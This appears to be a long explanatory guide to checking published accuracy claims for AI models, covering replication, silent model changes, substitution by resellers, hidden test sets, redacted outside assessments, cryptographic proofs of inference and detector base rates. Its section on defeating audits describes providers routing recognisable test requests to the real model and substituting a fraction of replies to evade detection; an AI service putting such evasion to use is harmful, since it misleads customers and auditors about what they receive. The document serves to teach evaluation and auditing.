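2. **Record the effort setting and check that it works.** Send 20 questions at the lowest and highest settings. If the replies use about the same number of tokens, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.
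3. **Use the interface the developer recommends.** If the published score came from another interface, run that one too, so that the difference doesn't look like a failed replication.
4. **Separate service errors from wrong answers.** Store each error code, so that the harness doesn't mark rate limits and time-outs as wrong answers. GPT-5.4's 0.3% on SecEval came from failed requests marked in this way. Report the number of blocked requests too. Berriche and colleagues had the provider's content filters switched off for both closed models, so a customer with the filters on might get lower scores on the same security questions.
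5. **Repeat the test on another day.** Identical requests can give different results a day later, as Zhu and Zhang found with their judge model. On GPQA Diamond, one run per day can reveal only a change of about 8 points or more, if the questions vary in difficulty as in Miller's example. Eight runs per day reduce this to about 3 points.
6. **Run control questions.** Send a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of every session, and run an open-weight model with a known score through the same code. A change in the first control suggests that the service has changed. An unexpected score on the second suggests a fault in the harness or in that model's host.

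### Detecting silent changes

Drift is a change in a service's behaviour over time. The best-known early evidence of it is a 2023 study, cited in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), in which the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed over several months.

Frequent checks are possible because a change in the model usually alters its token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly requests to 189 endpoints over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked two of the companies for details, both declined, but one said it makes changes regularly.

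Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but the method used to find them works only on services that reveal token probabilities, so this doesn't show that closed models are more stable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's text output. It finds prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model alters how often each appears. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

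Repeating a fixed set of control prompts can detect a change in a closed model, but it doesn't measure the change's effect on accuracy. If the responses to these prompts change halfway through a benchmark run, the evaluator should report the two halves separately or start again, because the combined score may mix results from two different models.

### Does the service run the model it names?

A provider can save money by serving a compressed or cheaper model under the advertised name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples of text:

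1. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, such as a local copy of the weights, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each.
2. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same character or token. This count is their similarity.
3. The program computes a distance between the two samples:

distance = average similarity within the service's replies + average similarity within the reference's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two

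4. The program shuffles the replies between the samples many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the claim that both samples come from the same model and settings.

Suppose replies from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the sources were identical, the distance would be close to zero.

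The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compressed and watermarked versions of five open models. It rarely detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which hardly alters the text. In a comparison of 13 models, five of them closed OpenAI models, it detected every complete replacement of one model with another, except for some between Llama models, where its power fell to about 75%.

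Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the published weights. At the 1% significance level they used, they would expect less than one such result by chance. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints all passed.) A failed test doesn't establish that an endpoint is less accurate, because the distance between two versions of a model was only moderately related to the gap in their scores on a programming benchmark.

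Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights to use as a reference. They can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's official service, or compare the official service's current replies with its earlier ones. They can't confirm that the official service runs the model described in a launch announcement unless the developer has published enough of that model's raw outputs.

#### What resellers deliver

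*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared official services with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models without documenting where the replies come from. The study found 17 shadow APIs in 187 academic papers and tested eight models on each of three services.

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested identity by fingerprinting, which sends chosen prompts and matches the replies against a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When they checked the method on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of genuine results and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

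A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% on Google's official service. The study doesn't establish the cause. A matching score on one benchmark is also weak evidence of a model's identity. The fingerprint of one "GPT-4o-mini" resembled that of Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, but on competition mathematics it scored only 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for the real GPT-4o-mini.

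#### What defeats the tests

A provider that recognises test requests can send them to the real model and send other users' requests to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. For each prompt, the tester collects one reply from the service and many from a local copy of the real model, scores them all, and records where the service's reply ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

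A host that substitutes only some of the replies is harder to detect. Honest hosts also differ in temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so a test has to tolerate those differences. When Mei and colleagues allowed for them, neither the rank test nor model equality testing had any power to detect a host that replaced 10% of 200 replies.

Their own method uses the claimed model's weights to measure how surprising each reply is:

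z = (total surprise of the reply's tokens − total surprise expected from the model) / standard deviation of that total

A program first finds the temperature at which the z-scores of the whole batch average about zero, which removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings would produce. At 26 ordinary endpoints, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. Its power to detect a 10% substitution for Qwen3.8-27B, again with 200 requests, depended heavily on the substitute:

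| Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Previous Qwen release, outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous Qwen release, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

Even a test that uses a model's full weights can fail to detect that an older version has been substituted, and testers of closed models don't have the weights. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the substitution either, because replacing 10% of the replies with replies from a model that scores 30 points lower reduces the score by only 3 points, about one standard error on GPQA Diamond.

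### Hidden test sets

Keeping the questions secret is the main protection against models that have learned the answers in training. The benchmark's makers, an independent testing group or a government institute can hold the questions. The holder should be able to test every developer's model and shouldn't depend on any of them for money. A developer can also keep its own private test, but then nobody else can check the result.

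Testing a closed model makes a private benchmark less secret, because every question goes to servers that the model's developer or a partner controls. The evaluator doesn't send the answer key, but experts or a stronger model could work out the answers. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts, so evaluators may avoid it for private benchmarks. That option exists for open-weight models, but the evaluator of a closed model usually has to rely on a contract that forbids the company to keep the questions or train on them, and has no direct way to check that the company complies.

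The evaluator can limit the damage by recording which questions went to which company and when. It can also keep some questions in reserve, use them once for an important claim and then replace them. A score is better evidence when the developer has never received the questions. But a small reserve gives a less precise score. With 50 questions, the standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points.

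### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath shows why access to the questions matters. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's result came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

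Both scores could be correct despite the gap. The tests used different sets of problems, OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold and more computation, and the released o3 wasn't the model OpenAI had tested in December. Customers never had access to that earlier model, so they couldn't repeat the announced test.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. The Decoder describes this funding as secret, and Epoch AI disclosed it publicly only when OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

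In January 2025, Epoch AI said it would withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. Comparing a model's score on these with its score on the rest can reveal an unfair advantage, provided the two groups are equally difficult. But with only 50 problems withheld, the gap has to be large to be statistically significant. A model that scored 50% on 250 problems whose solutions its developer had would need to score about 35% or less on the other 50. The comparison also can't detect any advantage from having seen the problems without the solutions.

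### What a matching score proves

An outsider who follows the steps above and gets the developer's published score, within the margin of error, has good evidence that the score didn't depend on an unpublished scaffold, a lenient extractor or a lucky run. The match is also good evidence that paying customers could get the same result on that date. It doesn't show that the model would do as well on new questions.

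Memorised test items are the main reason. Let a be the model's accuracy on questions it hasn't memorised, and s the share of the benchmark whose answers it has memorised. Then

reported accuracy = s + (1 − s) · a

A model with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised a fifth of a test's answers scores 76%. Anyone who repeats the test will also get about 76%, even with a better harness, more runs or a later test date, because the memorised answers are still in the weights.

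Outsiders can look for traces of memorisation in a model's replies, such as details that the question doesn't contain or agreement with known errors in the answer key. OpenAI found such a detail in GPT-5.2's reasoning on SWE-bench Verified, but customers of a closed model may see only a summary of its reasoning, or none of it. Replies without such traces are therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised anything.

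A more direct test is to write new questions after the model's release, match their difficulty to the old ones and compare the scores. Detecting the six-point inflation in this example takes about 420 questions in each set, more than twice the size of GPQA Diamond. A lower score on the new questions might only mean that they are harder, so the evaluator can also run both sets on models released before the original benchmark was published, which can't have memorised either set. If those models score equally on both but the newer model does much worse on the new questions, the most likely explanation is memorisation or tuning to the benchmark.

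## Judging an accuracy claim that outsiders cannot re-run

Anyone with an account and enough money can re-run the tests behind many published scores, but not all. A developer may report a result for a model it hasn't released, or for a benchmark that only its own staff can see. It may also show the evidence to one outside group and redact much of it for everyone else. Readers can still learn something from such results, though usually less than they would expect from the headline.

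### Scores on a company's own benchmark

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists a coding benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 68.5%. OpenAI estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or explain who checked them, and it reports no scores for Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on this benchmark. Ganhotra found that Anthropic's release of Opus 4.7 also included an internal coding test that compared the model only with its predecessor.

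If OpenAI ran both models on the same tasks in the same scaffold, most faults in the benchmark affect both scores alike, so the figures are reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 at this kind of task. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tasks, which is not reported. Without pairing results by task or repeating runs, the 4.6-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 750 tasks or more. With 100 tasks, its standard error would be 6.4 points. Tasks that take 20 hours each are expensive to build, so the set may well be small.

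Staff may also have tuned the model to the test, so progress on it can overstate progress elsewhere.

The Expert-SWE figures can't be used to rank models across companies, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still trail a rival. On SWE-Bench Pro, in the same announcement, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. OpenAI noted that labs had seen signs of memorisation on that benchmark.

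Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reveals far more about its private benchmark. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that CursorBench tasks come from real requests by the company's engineers. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies a task and a reference solution. AI agents grade the results because short and ambiguous requests have many valid solutions. Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months and checks its rankings against data from live use.

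Cursor does rank rival companies' models, but it has a model of its own in the ranking, Composer 2.5. Cursor gives these results for version 3.1:

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |

Composer doesn't rank first, which is mild evidence that the test isn't slanted in its favor. But the result still supports its main selling point, price, because it nearly matches GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost. Its rank also depends on the settings used for its rivals. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% at their default settings, which puts Composer ahead of both.

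Cursor's business ties matter too. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, obtained the right to buy Cursor in April 2026. In August, Musk announced that Grok 4.6, a model from his own AI business, had taken first place on CursorBench. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) gives the scores on version 3.2 as 70.8% for Grok and 70.5% for Fable 5. There is no sign that Cursor favoured Grok. However, if the two models' results are not paired by task, a 0.3-point lead would need more than 170,000 tasks to be statistically significant. Fable 5's score dropped by 2.4 points between versions 3.1 and 3.2, which is eight times Grok's lead.

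Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard. Finding the same figure in both places doesn't confirm it.

### Models and settings that nobody outside can run

When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, the model's best scores came from the "max" setting, which Meta had not yet released. TechRepublic reports that Artificial Analysis gave "xhigh", the setting customers could use, 61 points on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. This result was the better guide for anyone choosing a model that week, though it doesn't refute Meta's scores, because both the setting and the tests were different.

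Outsiders can test a claim like Meta's later if the developer releases the same version. This may not happen. OpenAI, for example, released a different version of o3 from the one behind its FrontierMath announcement. A developer could publish a hash of the tested weights with the score, then confirm at release whether the released weights match it. Outsiders would still have to take the company's word for the match unless it also used one of the proof methods described below.

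### Evidence that only one outsider has seen

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study in 2026 by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and read internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

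The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even the public figure therefore depends partly on models that outsiders can't run.

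METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

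Such a report is still much better evidence than the company's own word. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the document, which METR was allowed to read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding, which required access to both versions, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

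In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. An evaluator that publishes such criticism is more believable when it agrees with a company.

Some reasons for caution remain. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it used free tokens from the company and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

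Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers can give weight to METR's judgement, but they have no basis for giving additional weight to evidence they can't see.

Redactions also vary in importance. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the group had removed and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR couldn't say the same about the 2026 assessment. The first thing to look for in a redacted report is therefore a statement of whether its findings depend on hidden evidence.

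Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing independently, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She is discussing the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Her argument applies less strongly to a benchmark score, because an evaluator can re-score stored outputs by a known rule and report the result with little personal judgement.

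### What developers have good reason to hide

Private questions are less likely to end up in training data, which is one of Jain's reasons for CursorBench. Tasks taken from real work may also contain confidential code. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors. It also treats details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive, which is reasonable when rivals could copy a costly discovery.

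These reasons justify hiding questions, answers and training methods, but they rarely justify hiding the number of questions, the number of runs, the error bar or the settings used for each model. A rival or an attacker would learn nothing useful from a statement such as "212 tasks, four runs each, the same scaffold for both models." When a company withholds even these details, readers shouldn't assume secrecy was necessary.

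### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | A figure that the company has to answer for | Nearly everything about how it got the figure |
| Described method | Readers can spot small samples and unequal settings | Whether the company followed the description |
| Released outputs | Anyone can re-score the replies | Which model wrote them, and whether the company picked its best run |
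| Outside evaluator with access | Someone other than the company has examined the data | The evaluator's independence, and the effect of redactions |
| Sealed test run by a neutral body | The company can't see the items or mark its own answers | Whether the test resembles real use, and whether the tested version is the one on sale |
| Result that anyone can check without the model | Nobody has to trust the company or an evaluator | How often the model succeeds |

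Expert-SWE has little more than a bare claim behind it, CursorBench has a described method, and METR's assessment comes from an outside evaluator with access. Ranking them from weakest to strongest in that order assumes that each kind of evidence is equally well produced. Complete outputs from 5,000 questions can be stronger evidence than an assessment by an outside evaluator who saw only summaries.

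OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement also contains an example of the strongest kind of claim. An internal version of the model, working in a custom harness, found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some pattern has to appear. The proof was later checked in Lean. Outsiders couldn't run that version of the model, but they don't need to, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. Anyone can likewise check the factors of a large number by multiplying them.

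A checked proof shows that the model solved one problem, but not how many others it tried and failed to solve, so readers can't calculate an accuracy rate from it. A developer can provide that rate by naming a fixed list of open problems in advance and reporting every attempt.

### Sealed tests of face recognition

NIST has tested commercial face recognition software for more than two decades, and its procedure lets companies keep their methods secret:

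1. The developer packages its software to fit an interface that NIST has published. It sends NIST the compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code or the training data.
2. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using images the developer doesn't have. These include visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures taken at border crossings.
3. The program compares pairs of images and gives each pair a similarity score.
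4. NIST chooses a threshold at which the program wrongly matches different people at a fixed rate, such as one in a million comparisons. It then measures how often the program fails to match two pictures of the same person.
5. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

Fixing the rate of false matches in the fourth step makes the programs comparable, because a developer could otherwise make its program miss fewer true matches by accepting more false ones. NIST also limits how often a developer can submit new software, which makes it harder to tune a program through repeated attempts.

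NIST's test still has limits. A developer may submit a version that differs from its product, and a good result on visa photographs doesn't guarantee a good result on images from a shop's security camera. Developers can also learn from each round of results and submit a new program that better suits NIST's images.

Language models are harder to test this way. Few developers would hand over the weights of their best model, and a test on the developer's own servers exposes the questions to the developer. One possible solution is to run the test on a machine that hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer.

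### Proving which model produced an answer

Secure hardware can do this with less computation. A special processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, and signs a statement that includes a hash of the code it loaded. An evaluator compares this hash with the one for the agreed program. The slowdown is often only a few per cent, but the evaluator has to trust the chip's maker and the people who can physically reach the machine. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from such processors by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory, an attack they called TEE.fail.

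A zero-knowledge proof instead relies on mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, in this case the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a file that ties it to one exact set of weights. It then attaches a proof to each reply, which the customer's computer uses to check that the committed weights produced that reply.

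Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing, compared with an ordinary run | About 72 times as much per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
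| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |

Producing and checking these proofs takes far too much computation for ordinary chat, but it may be practical for a benchmark. The prototype handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. At that rate, proofs for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, at 1,024 tokens each, would take about half an hour to produce and just under an hour to check. A model that used 20 times as many tokens for its reasoning would need about ten hours of GPU time.

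The proof shows only that the given weights produced the reply. It doesn't correct a wrong answer key or reveal memorised answers, and a company can still prove ten runs and publish only the best. A more basic weakness, which Pogorelec reports, is that the prototype's makers don't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all correspond to the same system.

### A claim of 98% on 100 private items

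Suppose a company sells a detector of AI-written text and claims 98% accuracy on a private test of 100 items. The 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 93.0% to 99.4%, so the detector's true error rate could be three times the advertised 2%.

The interval also assumes that the company ran the test once. If the true accuracy is 95%, a single test of 100 items gives 98% or better about 12% of the time. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is 47%. (Repeats on the same 100 items would have a smaller effect.)

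Even a true accuracy of 98% can mislead a buyer, because the usefulness of an alarm depends on how common the target is. Suppose the detector catches 98% of AI-written essays (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of human-written ones (its specificity). A university runs it on 10,000 essays, of which 5% are AI-written:

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 490 | 190 | 680 |
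| Cleared | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 490 of the 680 alarms are right, or 72%, and 190 students face a false accusation. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = s · b / (s · b + (1 − t)(1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, t the specificity and b the share of true cases, also called the base rate. If half the essays were AI-written, 98% of the alarms would be right. If 1% were, only 33% would be.

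A small test leaves the share of correct alarms very uncertain. If the company's 100 items were 50 of each kind, with one error in each group, the 95% interval for the specificity runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. With the sensitivity at 98% and the base rate at 5%, the share of correct alarms could be from about 33% to 94%. A buyer who needs to know how far to trust an alarm should ask for a much larger test on human-written essays.

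### Two claims that met an outside test

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC's complaint cited independent testing in which the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, little better than chance. It also alleged that Workado had built the tool for academic writing but advertised it for a much wider range of text. The final order, in August 2025, barred the company from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence and required it to keep that evidence and notify customers. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the figures. The case still shows that a detector's accuracy on one kind of text can be a very poor guide to its accuracy on another.

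In an older case, outsiders tested the Epic sepsis model after hospitals had adopted it. Epic, which makes hospital records software, supplied the model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

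At the study's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a specificity of 83%. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so only 12% of the alerts were right, as the formula above predicts. Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals need to choose a threshold that suits them. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The change is consistent with the study's main lesson, that a model's score at hospitals chosen by its developer may not hold at another hospital.

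### What the law makes companies disclose

The FTC acted after Workado had made its claim. Some newer laws require disclosure in advance, but few make companies publish enough for outsiders to check a benchmark score.

The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to state its accuracy and the metrics used. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also document their evaluation results and give that documentation to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it.

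California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't cover ordinary accuracy claims, but its redaction rule would suit them well. Mowshowitz supports a congressional subpoena as a more forceful remedy for METR's hidden evidence.

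### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can ask the following questions without demanding the secret test items:

| Question | What to conclude if there is no answer |
|---|---|
| Which version and setting did you test, and can we buy it? | The score may belong to a different product |
| How many items were there, and how wide is the interval? | A lead of a few points may be chance |
| Who wrote and checked the answer key? | The score may include the key's errors |
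| Could the model, or the people who tuned it, have seen the items? | The score may not carry over to new material |
| How many runs and configurations did you try, and which did you report? | The figure may be the best of several |
| Did you run rivals' models with the same tools and effort? | The figure supports no ranking |
| What are the false-alarm and miss rates? | Nobody can work out how many alarms will be right |
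| Who outside the company checked the raw outputs, and what could you remove from their report? | The claim rests on the company's word |

A buyer's most useful request is for a trial on their own material. The buyer can label 400 typical items, keep the labels private and run the product once. If it scores 98%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, and the result applies to the buyer's own work. If the target is rare, the sample needs extra items that contain it, and the buyer should then calculate the share of alarms that are correct, based on how often the target occurs in practice.

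If the vendor doesn't answer, the buyer shouldn't conclude that the claim is false. A careful report attributes the figure to whoever measured it and names the missing facts:

- **For the detector:** "The vendor reports 98% accuracy on 100 private items. It hasn't said how many tests it ran, and we can't estimate how many alarms would be right in our use."
- **For Expert-SWE:** "OpenAI reports a higher score for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 on its own coding test. It hasn't published the number of tasks or any rival's score, so the result doesn't show which company's model is best."
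- **For METR's assessment:** "METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Most of the evidence it found most informative is not public."
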